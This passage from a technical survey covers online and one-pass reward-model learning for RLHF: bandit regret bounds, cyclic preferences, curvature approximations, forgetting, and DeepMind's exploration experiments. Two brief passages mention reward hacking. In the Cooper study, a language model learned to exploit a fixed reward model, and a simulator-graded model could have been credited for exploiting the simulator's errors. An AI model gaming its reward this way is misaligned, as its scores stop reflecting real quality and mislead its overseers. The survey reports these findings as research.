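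In the proof's worst case, all options have nearly the same high score, so the outcome of every observation is nearly certain. A system that can compare any two responses avoids this problem, because a comparison between two such options would be nearly even. The experiments of Liu and colleagues are consistent with this. Adding options with low reward but uncertain outcomes greatly reduced the number of rounds needed to find a good recommendation. MULOG kept selecting these options, while methods designed for cumulative regret, including ECOLog, avoided them.

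The second result concerns the number of features, $d$. In *Logistic Bandits with Õ(√(dT)) Regret without Context Diversity Assumptions*, Bae and Lee (2026) consider a learner that chooses among a finite number of options in each of $T$ rounds. Earlier algorithms had regret of order $\sqrt{dT}$ only if the options' features varied in every direction. Bae and Lee's algorithm, SupSplitLog, published in April 2026, removes that condition. It computes a first estimate from one part of the data and corrects it with a single Newton step on the rest. This separation keeps the error bound for any fixed direction from growing with $d$.

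For comparisons, such a bound would apply to the score gap of one particular pair. With 4,096 features, replacing $d$ by $\sqrt d$ saves a factor of 64. But the full regret bound is

$$\kappa\sqrt{dT}+\kappa^{2.5}d^{2.5},$$

so a $\kappa$ of 150 more than cancels the saving. The proof also requires that earlier choices do not affect which options appear later. A fixed pool of responses satisfies this, but a language model that trains on the reward model between rounds does not. And although SupSplitLog takes only one Newton step, it recomputes that step from stored data whenever the first estimate changes.

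### Preferences that run in a circle

All the results above assume that each response has one score. Suppose three equally large groups judge an accurate response, a brief one and a friendly one. The first group prefers them in that order, the second prefers brief, then friendly, then accurate, and the third prefers friendly, then accurate, then brief. Two thirds of people then prefer accurate to brief, two thirds brief to friendly, and two thirds friendly to accurate. *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (2025) notes that averaging can produce such cycles even when every individual is consistent.

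No set of scores can represent a cycle of preferences. In the extreme case, each response in the cycle always beats the next one, and each of these pairs appears equally often. A calculation in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) implies that every Bradley-Terry model then has an average loss of at least $\ln2$, which is the loss from predicting 50% every time.

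The generalized bilinear preference model can represent cycles. It replaces the weight vector with a matrix $\Theta$:

$$P(a\succ a')=\sigma\big(\phi(a)^\top\Theta\,\phi(a')\big),\qquad \Theta^\top=-\Theta .$$

The condition on $\Theta$ ensures that swapping the responses turns a probability $p$ into $1-p$. For example, if three responses are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1, and $\Theta$ has 2 and −2 off the diagonal and zeros on it, each response beats the next with probability 85%. The linear Bradley-Terry model is a special case if one feature is constant.

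There may no longer be a best response, so the goal becomes a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the example, the equilibrium policy chooses each response a third of the time. A policy that always gave the same response would lose 85% of its comparisons to its strongest opponent, a shortfall of 0.35 from a 50% win rate. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, add up this shortfall over all rounds. Their version includes a penalty on both policies, such as one for moving away from a reference model. They count only the first policy's shortfall, so the second policy can explore freely.

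Their February 2026 paper analyses two algorithms. Greedy sampling refits $\Theta$ every round, then takes the first response from the equilibrium for the current estimate and the second from an exploration policy. Explore-then-commit takes both responses from the exploration policy for a fixed period, fits a low-rank $\Theta$ once, and uses its equilibrium from then on. Let $b$ be the weight of the penalty, $2r$ the largest allowed rank of $\Theta$, and $C$ (at most $1/d$) a measure of how well the exploration policy covers every feature direction. The bounds below omit constants and logarithms.

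| Algorithm | Bound with a fixed penalty | Bound that does not depend on the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy sampling | $\kappa d^4/(bC)$ | $d^2\sqrt{\kappa T/C}$ |
| Explore-then-commit | $(\kappa/C^2)\sqrt{rT/b}$ | $(\kappa^2rT^2/C^4)^{1/3}$ |

The first bound for greedy sampling grows only like $(\log T)^2$, because the penalty makes the shortfall proportional to the square of the estimation error. $\kappa$ remains in the bounds even though regret is in units of probability, because the proofs use the smallest slope for every comparison. Explore-then-commit is meant for many features and a low rank, but its guarantee holds only after on the order of 2 billion rounds with 10 features, the best possible coverage, $r=1$ and $\kappa=150$.

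Neither algorithm is one-pass. The model is still a logistic regression on products of features, so a second-order one-pass update is possible in principle. With $d$ features, it would have to learn $d(d-1)/2$ weights. For 64 features, that is 2,016 weights and a curvature matrix of about 4 million entries, which grows to about 70 trillion entries for 4,096 features.

### What a Bradley-Terry estimate converges to

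A developer can still fit a Bradley-Terry model to preferences that don't follow it. According to *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026), maximum likelihood then converges to the scores whose predictions are closest to the true probabilities in Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $q(z)$ is how often a pair with feature difference $z$ appears and $P(z)$ is how often its first response wins, these scores satisfy

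$$\sum_z q(z)\big(P(z)-\sigma(z^\top\theta)\big)z=0 .$$

This is also where the average one-pass gradient is zero. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that Elo's update has exactly one such point if the pairings connect all the players. The ratings stay near it with a small fixed step and converge to it with suitably shrinking steps. Without regularization or projection, a second-order update has the same target, because $H$ changes the steps but not where the average gradient is zero.

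The target depends on $q$. Hamilton and colleagues show that whenever differences between scores cannot reproduce the true probabilities, at least two schedules of pairings lead to different final ratings. The table gives the fitted scores for the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 85% of the time.

| Share of comparisons (A–B, B–C, C–A) | Scores of A, B, C | Predicted chance that A beats C |
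|---|---|---|
| A third each | 0, 0, 0 | 50% |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.83, 0, −0.83 | 84% |
| 50%, 50%, none | 1.73, 0, −1.73 | 97% |

The true chance is 15%. More data would not correct any of these predictions, but $H$ keeps growing, so the confidence set shrinks around scores that describe the preferences badly.

If the system chooses pairs using its current estimate, $q$ changes as the system learns. This also changes the target, so the ratings may never converge. A developer who has stored the comparisons can later give rare pairs more weight and refit, but a one-pass method has to choose each comparison's weight when it arrives.

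These failures matter less for prediction than the example suggests. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight datasets, including chess, tennis and Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two language models' answers. They rejected the model on all eight. They also compared Elo with Elo2k, which gives each player several numbers and can represent cycles the same way the bilinear model does.

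Elo's average loss exceeds that of the best fixed Bradley-Terry scores by at most order $\sqrt{N/T}$ for $N$ players and $T$ games, whether or not the Bradley-Terry model is correct. Elo2k can fit more patterns but has more parameters to estimate. On StarCraft, with about 39 games per player, Elo had a loss of 0.571 and Elo2k 0.583. On the card game Hearthstone, with 27 types of deck and about 4,600 games for each, Elo2k did better, with a loss of 0.685 against Elo's 0.690. On Chatbot Arena, where Tang and colleagues had about 23,000 votes per language model, Elo2k still did no better than Elo, with a loss of 0.6611 against 0.6607.

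## One-pass updates on language-model features: approximations and experiments

The second-order one-pass update keeps a $d\times d$ curvature matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries for 4,096 language-model features. Li and colleagues considered this too computationally demanding, and in their experiments they used a single number in place of everything the matrix records about past comparisons. If only the reward model's last layer changes, however, keeping the exact matrix is practical, and a full refit often is too.

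### The cost of the exact matrix

At four bytes per number, the matrix takes 67 MB. One feature difference takes 16 KB, so 30,000 of them take about 0.5 GB.

The Sherman–Morrison formula keeps the inverse up to date without a new matrix inversion. If a comparison adds curvature $c$ along $z$, and $u=H^{-1}z$, then

$$(H+c\,zz^\top)^{-1}=H^{-1}-\frac{c}{1+c\,z^\top u}\,uu^\top .$$

Computing $u$ takes $d^2$ multiplications and the correction takes another $d^2$, for a total of about 34 million. The step reuses $u$, so it adds almost no computation.

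Producing the features takes far more computation than learning from them with the exact update, although Li and colleagues call even order $d^2$ demanding for large models. A network with 8 billion parameters does roughly 8 billion multiplications for every token (a word or part of a word) that it reads, about 240 times as many as the exact update, and the two responses in a comparison can easily contain a thousand tokens. The matrix becomes impossibly large only if developers train all the layers, since 8 billion weights would require $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries.

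### Conjugate gradients and damping

Li and colleagues reduce the complexity to order $d$ with Hessian-vector products. Each product multiplies the curvature matrix by a vector $p$. Software can compute it by differentiating the inner product of the gradient and $p$, without building the matrix. The conjugate gradient method then solves $\tilde H_tv=g_t$ by improving a guess for $v$ along one search direction at a time, with one product per direction. The update moves the weights by $-\eta v$ and omits the projection.

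For a single comparison, the product is $\dot\sigma\,z\,(z^\top p)$, which takes about $2d$ multiplications. For the accumulated curvature, it is a sum of such terms over all past comparisons. Computing that sum exactly would require the stored comparisons, so the method would no longer be one-pass. Li and colleagues therefore use only the curvature of the newest loss and add a multiple of the identity matrix, called damping, to represent the past:

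$$\tilde H_t\approx\nabla^2\ell_t(\theta_t)+\lambda_tI,\qquad \lambda_t=\lambda_0\min\{1,f(t/T)\}.$$

The function $f$ increases over time, for example linearly. All their experiments use $\lambda_0=0.8$ and at most three conjugate gradient steps.

With one comparison at a time, this system has a simple solution:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta\,\frac{y_t-\sigma(s)}{\lambda_t+\dot\sigma(s)\|z_t\|^2}\;z_t,\qquad s=z_t^\top\theta_t .$$

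This is a gradient step with an adjustable length. It moves the weights along $z_t$, whereas the exact update moves them along $H_t^{-1}z_t$. Earlier comparisons therefore no longer affect the direction. With a batch of eight comparisons, the method can weigh the eight feature differences against each other, but it still treats all other directions alike.

Suppose 1,000 nearly even comparisons have tested politeness and none has tested whether a date is correct. With $\lambda=\eta=1$, the exact update's next step is about 200 times longer for the date than for politeness. The damped update takes equally long steps for both, so it loses the main advantage of a second-order method.

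The schedule also shortens the steps only a little. For a nearly even choice with $z$ of length 1, the factor multiplying the gradient falls from about $4\eta$ at the start to $0.95\eta$ at the end, whereas the exact factor would keep falling roughly like $1/t$ in a well-tested direction. Since the schedule depends on the total number of comparisons $T$, a system with an open-ended stream would have to guess $T$.

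Li and colleagues also replace the rules for choosing pairs, because computing the uncertainty $\|z\|_{H^{-1}}$ requires the matrix. In the active setting, they sample several responses to a prompt and select the ones with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. In deployment, they pair the highest-scoring response with another ranked near the top.

The active rule favours pairs with a large predicted gap, but the outcomes of these pairs are usually predictable and therefore less informative. *Active Reward Modeling* (Shen et al., 2025) instead selects comparisons by their Fisher information about the last layer's weights. It also finds that comparing responses to different prompts makes labelling considerably more efficient.

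The experiments use a different curvature matrix and different selection rules from those assumed in the theorems of Li and colleagues, so the theorems don't apply to them. Good results would show that the simplified method works, but they wouldn't test the guarantees.

### Sketching the curvature matrix

A sketch keeps the most important directions of the matrix and drops the rest. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multinomial Logistic Bandit via Frequent Directions*, applied this idea to OFUL-MLogB, whose update Li and colleagues had adapted for reward models. They replace $H_t$ with

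$$Z_t=\lambda I+V_t\Lambda_tV_t^\top ,$$

where $V_t$ holds $m$ perpendicular directions and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda_t$ holds the curvature along each.

When a new comparison adds a direction to the $m$ already in the sketch, the Frequent Directions method subtracts the smallest of the $m+1$ curvatures from all of them and drops the direction left at zero. If $m=2$ and the curvatures are 10, 4 and 1, the sketch keeps 9 and 3. The total subtracted so far, $\rho$, measures the error.

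The sketch never overstates the curvature. In every direction, the exact matrix is at most $\Delta=1+\rho/\lambda$ times the sketched one. A poor sketch therefore leads to longer steps and a wider confidence set, which is safer than false certainty. For two outcomes, He and colleagues prove that regret is at most of order

$$\Delta_T\,(d\ln\Delta_T+m)\sqrt{T/\kappa_*},$$

up to logarithms. The confidence radius still has no factor of $\kappa$. The memory is of order $dm$ and the time per update of order $dm^2$, including the projection, which becomes a search for a single number.

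This works better when the curvature is concentrated in fewer directions. Suppose a million nearly even comparisons, with $z$ of length 1, have added a total curvature of 250,000 across 4,096 features. The sketch keeps 409 directions, a tenth of the total, as in He and colleagues' experiments. If 99% of the curvature lies in 100 directions, $\rho$ is at most about 8. If the curvature is spread evenly, the limit on $\rho$ is about 610 and grows in proportion to $T$. With $\lambda=1$, the regret bound then grows faster than $T$ and is uninformative. *Efficient Linear Bandits via Cluster-Aware Sketching* (2026) describes a similar "linear regret trap" for fixed-size sketches in linear bandits. The DBSLinUCB algorithm avoids it by adjusting the sketch size during learning.

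He and colleagues tested their method on MNIST images of handwritten digits, where the learner had to pick the 1 from ten different digits. With 785 features, the sketch reduced the time per round by about 80% and increased regret by about 10%. On synthetic data with 400 features and two outcomes, it cut the time by over 80%, with similar regret. These tests don't show how concentrated the curvature is for language-model features.

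The savings are relative to a version that, according to He and colleagues, takes order $d^3$ time per round. Compared with the rank-one formula at $d=4{,}096$, the sketch saves time only if $m$ is below about 90, ignoring constants. With $m=409$ directions, it uses a tenth of the memory but about 20 times as many operations.

### The experiments on Llama and Qwen

Li and colleagues took features from two language models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and trained only the last layer in the main experiments. Most of the comparisons came from UltraFeedback-binarized, where GPT-4 scored four answers to each prompt. Each pair consists of the highest-scoring answer, labeled as preferred, and one chosen at random from the other three. The experiments therefore measure agreement with GPT-4 rather than with people.

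In the passive experiment, the methods learned from 30,000 randomly drawn comparisons. The one-pass method reached a lower loss sooner than the maximum-likelihood baseline and was more accurate on held-out comparisons. Both results held for both models on UltraFeedback and for Llama on a mixture of preference datasets.

The one-pass method reached a lower training loss than the baseline, which used stochastic gradient descent. This suggests that the baseline had not converged, because a finished maximum-likelihood fit has the lowest possible training loss by definition. The gap narrowed when Li and colleagues added Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, to both methods. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how quickly the two optimizers reduce the loss than about how accurate one-pass estimation is compared with a full refit.

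In the active experiment, each method could use only 6,400 comparisons, in batches of eight. The table shows each method's accuracy on held-out comparisons, with the reported spread, and its training time.

| Method | Llama accuracy | Llama time | Qwen accuracy | Qwen time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, random pairs | 69.51 ± 0.5% | 4,876 s | 67.36 ± 0.5% | 4,653 s |
| Maximum likelihood, chosen pairs | 69.82 ± 0.4% | 4,982 s | 67.25 ± 0.4% | 4,701 s |
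| One-pass, random pairs | 68.97 ± 0.6% | 1,456 s | 66.80 ± 0.5% | 1,312 s |
| One-pass, chosen pairs | 70.43 ± 0.3% | 1,489 s | 67.11 ± 0.5% | 1,325 s |

With chosen pairs, the one-pass method was 0.61 percentage points more accurate on Llama and 0.14 points less accurate on Qwen. With random pairs, it was about half a point less accurate on both. These gaps are about the size of the spread. The one-pass method was 0.16 points less accurate on average across all four comparisons, so the results are compatible with no difference in accuracy.

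The evidence for choosing pairs is also mixed. Choosing them raised the one-pass method's accuracy on Llama by 1.46 points, but the other three changes in accuracy were between −0.11 and +0.31 points.

The difference in time is much clearer, a factor of about 3.3 on Llama and 3.5 on Qwen, but it probably has little to do with the last layer. The one-pass run on Llama took about 1.9 seconds per batch, while three conjugate gradient steps for eight comparisons require only about 200,000 multiplications, which take a small fraction of a millisecond. Most of that time must have gone elsewhere, presumably into running the language model.

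The deployment experiment split the prompts into 20 chunks. After each chunk, a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, generated 64 responses, and a selection rule picked pairs from them. An existing reward model judged the pairs, and the new preferences were used to update both the reward model under test and the language model. Li and colleagues compared their selection rule with choosing random pairs, the two best responses, or the best and the worst. Their rule gave the highest cumulative reward with both estimators and also did better than DPO. The two estimators performed similarly with the same selection rule, so the gain came from the choice of pairs, not from the one-pass update.

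### Refitting from the last estimate

A fairer rival would store the features and start each refit from the last estimate. Once there are thousands of comparisons, a new batch barely moves the minimum, so the solver may need only a few passes. Each pass over $t$ comparisons takes about $2td$ multiplications, half for the scores and half for the gradient. The exact one-pass update takes about $2bd^2$ for a batch of $b$ comparisons. If the solver needs $p$ passes, the two methods require the same computation when

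$$t=\frac{bd}{p} .$$

With 4,096 features and an update after every comparison, a refit that makes one pass over the data takes less computation than an online update until there are 4,096 comparisons. With batches of eight, the crossover moves to about 33,000 comparisons, more than the whole passive experiment used. With batches of 1,000 and ten passes per refit, it moves to about 410,000. The number of passes is uncertain because gradient methods can need many when the curvature differs greatly between directions.

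The table gives approximate costs at $d=4{,}096$, ignoring constant factors for the sketches.

| Method | Memory | Multiplications | Record of past curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matrix, rank-one formula | 67 MB | 34 million per comparison | Complete |
| Sketch with 409 directions | 6.7 MB | 690 million per comparison | 409 directions |
| Sketch with 32 directions | 0.5 MB | 4.5 million per comparison | 32 directions |
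| Damping, batches of eight | 0.2 MB | 25,000 per comparison | One number |
| Refit on 30,000 stored comparisons | 492 MB | 246 million per pass | Recomputed from the data |

In the active experiment, ten passes after each of the 800 batches would take about 210 billion multiplications in total, or about 21 seconds on an ordinary processor doing 10 billion per second. On Llama, the maximum-likelihood run took roughly 3,500 seconds longer than the one-pass run, so refitting the last layer on stored features could hardly account for the difference. If the baseline ran the language model on the same responses more than once, storing the features would remove most of the difference.

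Other work with stored features supports this estimate. In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a three-layer network on 10,000 comparisons and evaluated it in 28 seconds on a CPU. Fine-tuning the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2B with LoRA, which trains small added matrices, took 4,755 seconds on a GPU. The three-layer network was about as accurate as the fine-tuned model on harmlessness but less accurate on helpfulness, where better and more plentiful labels helped the fine-tuned model more. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) fitted Bradley-Terry models to 4,096 fixed features and ran 33 fits just to choose their settings. They limited one dataset to 200 users because of the computation needed to produce the features, not to fit the models.

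Stored comparisons also let developers correct mistakes. Eldagla and colleagues found that the published code for an earlier method, LoRe, formatted preferred responses as plain text but rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks. The model could identify rejected responses by their punctuation, and its held-out accuracy was about 98%. With consistent formatting, accuracy fell to about 59%. Because they had the original texts, they could recompute the features and fit the model again. A one-pass system would have kept the error in its weights and curvature matrix, because the data needed to correct them would be gone.

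### When discarding comparisons still makes sense

Li and colleagues recommend one-pass updates for small devices with little memory. Such a device could hardly run an 8-billion-parameter network itself, so the recommendation suits one that receives features from a server along with each response. For a single user, however, storing the data may take less space than storing the exact matrix, since two hundred feature differences take 3.3 MB, a twentieth of the matrix's size. A small sketch or the damped update would need less space than either, but would keep a cruder record of past data.

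A second reason is that a contract or privacy rule may forbid keeping users' comparisons. The one-pass method can then continue to learn, while a refit couldn't use the older data. But deleting the comparisons doesn't remove all the information in them. After the first comparison, $H-\lambda I$ is a multiple of $zz^\top$, so anyone with $H$ can recover the feature difference $z$ up to its sign and length. Later comparisons make this harder, but the developer would still need to protect $H$.

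When the model must stay current, one-pass updates save the most storage and computation on very long streams. Storing ten million feature differences takes 164 GB, and one pass over them takes about 2,400 times as many multiplications as one exact update. However, the network that produces the features may change before such a long stream ends, and the curvature matrix is valid only for the original network.

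## Updating a whole neural reward model as choices arrive, 2022 to 2026

The guarantees for one-pass updates assume fixed features, but developers usually train every layer of a reward model, which changes the features. The updates can still work in practice. In 2026, Google DeepMind updated a 9-billion-parameter reward model after every 64 choices, in a system that needed less than a tenth of the labels that offline training did. The reduction came mainly from what the system compared and how it trained the language model, and incremental updates made that practical.

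### One epoch is already one pass

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained the reward model for InstructGPT for a single epoch, or one pass through the training set. The model had 6 billion parameters and learned from rankings for about 33,000 prompts. With more epochs it quickly overfitted, and its loss on held-out comparisons rose visibly. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference.

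A single pass over the pairs can still reuse each response many times. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the network overfitted in one pass. They solved this by putting all the pairs from each prompt into the same update.

Single-epoch training is therefore already a one-pass method, though without the guarantees. Unlike in learning on a live stream, developers shuffle the data first and lower the learning rate towards an end point they know in advance. The optimizer, Adam, also keeps a much weaker record of past data than the curvature matrix $H$. It stores running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. With InstructGPT's settings, a batch's share of the squared-gradient average halves after about 14 more batches, whereas $H$ keeps every comparison's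 contribution.

In the linear model, repeated passes over the data only bring the estimate closer to the full refit. A large network can memorize individual comparisons, so repetition can make it less accurate on new ones. But one epoch isn't always best. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, lists 18 of the best models its developers trained, eight of them for two epochs.

### Retraining on fresh comparisons

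A reward model also needs new data, because the language model's responses change during training. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that their reward models were less reliable at high scores, where there were few comparisons. They collected comparisons of responses from their best language models, mixed them with the old data, trained new reward models and repeated the process. They called this "online" but noted that the term usually means continuing to train the same model.

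One experiment used two training sets of about 44,000 comparisons each to check that the benefit didn't come from having more data. One set contained only the original data, and the other drew two thirds of its comparisons from improved models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the language model trained with the second set.

Meta followed a similar routine for its Llama 2 chat models, collecting comparisons in weekly batches and training five successive versions. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons, and again recommends training the reward model for a single epoch. It warns that the reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly if it isn't trained on responses from the latest language model.

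Retraining on all the data takes more computation with each round. With $n$ equal batches, it processes $(n+1)/2$ times as many comparisons as a single pass, which is 3 times as many for five batches and about 25 times for fifty. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested two options that take less computation over four rounds: training on only the newest comparisons, or on a fixed-size sample from all rounds. Both produced worse language models than training on all the data, as scored by the larger reward model that stood in for human judges. Averaging the successive reward models didn't close the gap at the smaller of two model sizes.

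Wolf and colleagues started each reward model from the same initial network, so the model trained on the newest batch had not been trained on any earlier batch. An incrementally updated model would have been trained once on every batch. The experiment therefore shows that old comparisons are valuable, but not that the developer has to keep them.

Another remedy is to reweight the stored comparisons. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) retrain the reward model on the old data but give more weight to pairs that the current language model is more likely to produce. They considered it infeasible to retrain after every update of the language model, so they did it after every 100,000 training samples. In one summarization test, the win rate was 59.6% with standard training and 68.6% with two stages of their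 method. Most of this gain came from penalizing movement away from the latest language model instead of the original one, a change that gave a win rate of 67.5% on its own.

### What changes when every layer trains

Let $w$ stand for all the weights of the network and $s(w)$ for the score gap between two responses. The gradient and second derivative of the loss are now

$$g=(\sigma(s)-y)\,\nabla s,\qquad \nabla^2\ell=\dot\sigma(s)\,\nabla s\,\nabla s^\top+(\sigma(s)-y)\,\nabla^2 s .$$

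In the linear model, $\nabla s$ is the feature difference $z$, which doesn't depend on the weights, and $\nabla^2s$ is zero. In a network, $\nabla s$ changes whenever the weights do, so a curvature matrix built from past values of $\nabla s$ goes out of date. The loss's second derivative also has a term containing $\nabla^2s$, which depends on which response the person chose and can make the curvature negative. When it does, the loss is not convex, and the proofs for the linear model fail.

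Suppose one feature represents politeness, and 1,000 nearly even comparisons have raised its curvature from 1 to 251. Further training then changes the lower layers so that the same feature represents whether a date is correct. $H$ still contains 251 for that feature, so a second-order update would adjust its weight about 250 times too slowly. The model would also apply the weight it learned for politeness to the correctness of dates.

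Updates can also damage what the network learned earlier. After a gradient step of size $\eta$ on a new comparison, the score gap of an old pair changes by approximately

$$\Delta s_{\text{old}}\approx\eta\,\big(y-\sigma(s_{\text{new}})\big)\,\nabla s_{\text{old}}^\top\nabla s_{\text{new}} .$$

If the two gradients are perpendicular, the old gap barely changes. Otherwise, training on the new choice can move it in the right or the wrong direction. The exact linear update puts an inverse curvature matrix between the two gradients, which limits changes in directions that old comparisons already cover, but ordinary neural training doesn't limit changes this way.

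### How much reward models forget

The most detailed measurements come from language models trained with DPO, which defines a response's reward as the change in its log-probability relative to a reference model. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one kind of preference and then another. The table shows how accurately the model still ranked held-out pairs of the first kind; the untrained model scores 50%.

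| Dataset | First preference | Second preference | Accuracy on the first, before the second stage | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helpful | Harmless | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Harmless | Helpful | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless | Helpful | 95.6% | 95.9% |

In the first row, the model lost two thirds of its improvement in accuracy, and the average reward gap fell from 0.731 to 0.228, but in the last row it lost nothing. Forgetting therefore depends on the preferences and their order. The gradients for the two preferences were nearly perpendicular in every dataset, so direct opposition between them doesn't explain the losses well. Small or indirect effects could still add up over many steps, and Bhandari and colleagues measured gradients only in the small matrices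 that LoRA adds to the network.

Some of the loss might reflect a real conflict between the preferences. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness ranked harmlessness pairs far worse than chance, and that one trained only on harmlessness did the same on helpfulness pairs. But models trained on a mixture learned both, and larger models learned them more easily. The order of the data therefore matters as well as its content. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tests order directly by training a language model on the same coding solutions, either in their original order or shuffled. The model fitted the newest batch about equally well in both cases, but with the original order its loss on older solutions stopped falling and slowly rose.

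Fine-tuning on a small amount of new data can also damage a reward model. *FLoRA* (2025) describes a robot whose reward model had learned to recognize a closed drawer. After fine-tuning on a few new preferences about style, the model gave high rewards only in a narrow range of situations, and the robot learned to avoid the left side of the drawer.

In mathematics, by contrast, a reward model stayed accurate through continual updates. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) updated a reward model alongside the language model. Each training pair contained a solution that a rule-based checker had accepted and one that another model had altered to be wrong. The reward model's accuracy on a separate benchmark stayed near 89.7%, varying by less than half a percentage point. When they kept the reward model fixed, the language model learned to exploit it, and the language model's average score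 on mathematics tests fell from 54.9% to 38.9%. With updates, the score rose to 58.0%.

This is an easier case than human preferences because the standard for a correct answer never changes. Training also went through the same 10,000 problems ten times, so the reward model kept seeing new solutions to old problems. Such repetition can help a model retain what it has learned. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026), a network that predicts rewards kept practically all its ability to recognize success on an old task, even as its internal features drifted, because training kept replaying old experience. Without replay, new tasks completely overwrote the old features. Developers can also replay old comparisons, but only if they store some of them.

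### Efficient Exploration at Scale

The largest test of incremental updates is from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (March 2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues started the language model and the reward model from the same 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. They used 200,000 training prompts in random order and collected one choice per prompt, in batches of 64.

A simulator, rather than people, made the choices. It scored the two responses with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro that Google had trained on real human feedback, then chose between them at random using the Bradley-Terry probabilities. The simulator also measured the win rate, which is its average probability of choosing the trained model's response over the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts.

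Asghari and colleagues compared four methods.

| Method | Responses compared | Reward model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two samples from the starting model | One update per batch | Trains after the reward model is complete |
| Periodic | Two samples from the latest model | Restarts every 400 batches, on all choices so far | Restarts every 400 batches |
| Online | A random pair from 16 samples of the current model | One update per batch | Updates after every batch |
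| Information-directed | The pair with the most uncertain choice among 16 samples | As online, plus 100 extra heads | Updates after every batch |

The online methods also needed a change to the language model's training. If the reward model gives one response a 70% chance of beating another, the basic rule reinforces the first with a signal of $0.7-0.5=0.2$ and the second with $-0.2$. With this rule, performance rose and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive number, an "affirmative nudge", to every signal. A nudge of 0.05, for example, would change the two signals to $0.25$ and $-0.15$. A lower learning rate or a return to an earlier version also avoided the collapse, but gave a lower win rate.

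All three alternatives did much better than offline training, and the information-directed method did best. It needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000.

The often-quoted 1,000-fold gain is a projection. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

$$\text{win rate}=1-\tfrac12\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

to each method's results, where $n$ is the number of choices and $a$ and $b$ are constants. The curves predict that a million choices with the information-directed method would match a billion offline. A billion is 5,000 times as many as the experiment used. Going from a tenfold to a 1,000-fold gain implies that $b$ is about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed method as for the offline one. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million choices would be about 230. The tenfold gain doesn't depend on this extrapolation.

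### Where the tenfold gain comes from

The offline method also updates its reward model one batch at a time, with nearly the same rule. The comparison therefore doesn't test a one-pass update against a full refit, and the gain can't come from a better estimator.

Offline training compares responses from the starting model throughout, while the online methods compare responses from a model that keeps improving. Bai and colleagues had already shown that fresher comparisons help even when their number stays the same. The information-directed method also chooses more informative pairs. Both online methods use the nudge and train the language model on additional pairs, including the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses. The published results don't show exactly how much each difference contributes to the gain.

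Incremental updates make it practical to use fresh data after every batch. With 200,000 prompts split into 3,125 batches, retraining the reward model from scratch after each batch would process about 1,560 times as many comparisons as a single pass, and the language model would need retraining too. Restarting only every 400 batches takes about four times as much reward-model training as a single pass over the first seven restarts, but each batch comes from a language model that is up to 400 batches out of date.

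Asghari and colleagues didn't test whether refitting on the same choices would have produced a more accurate reward model. They also didn't report their model's accuracy on earlier comparisons. Forgetting was probably a small problem here because the prompts came in random order, so every topic kept returning. Only the style and quality of the responses drifted, and the reward model mainly had to score the current ones. Data from real users would be a harder test because their interests change over time.

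The simulator also made the task easier in other ways. Its choices followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, without cycles, tired annotators or disagreements between people. It also graded the results, so a language model that learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes would have received credit for doing so. But the simulator was much larger than the 9-billion-parameter reward model, which made the task harder because the reward model had to approximate complicated preferences.

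### Disagreement between heads

The information-directed method measures uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of models whose disagreement indicates how uncertain their predictions are. Training 100 separate 9-billion-parameter networks would take far too much computation, so Asghari and colleagues attached 100 small networks, or heads, to one shared network. Each head adds a fixed random function to a trainable one. Where the choices provide enough information, training should correct for the random part and bring the heads into agreement, while elsewhere their predictions stay different. The heads and their random functions add less than 5% to the number of parameters.

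For each prompt, the system picks from the 120 possible pairs of the 16 responses the pair for which the heads' predicted choice probabilities vary most. One prompt was to classify a comment about water-rich foods as positive or negative. The predictions varied least for "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, and most for "positive" and "Neutral".

The curvature matrix gives the variance of a score gap, $z^\top H^{-1}z$, up to a constant. The ensemble rule uses the variance of a choice probability, which for small uncertainties is approximately

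$$\mathrm{Var}[\sigma(s)]\approx\dot\sigma(s)^2\,\mathrm{Var}[s].$$

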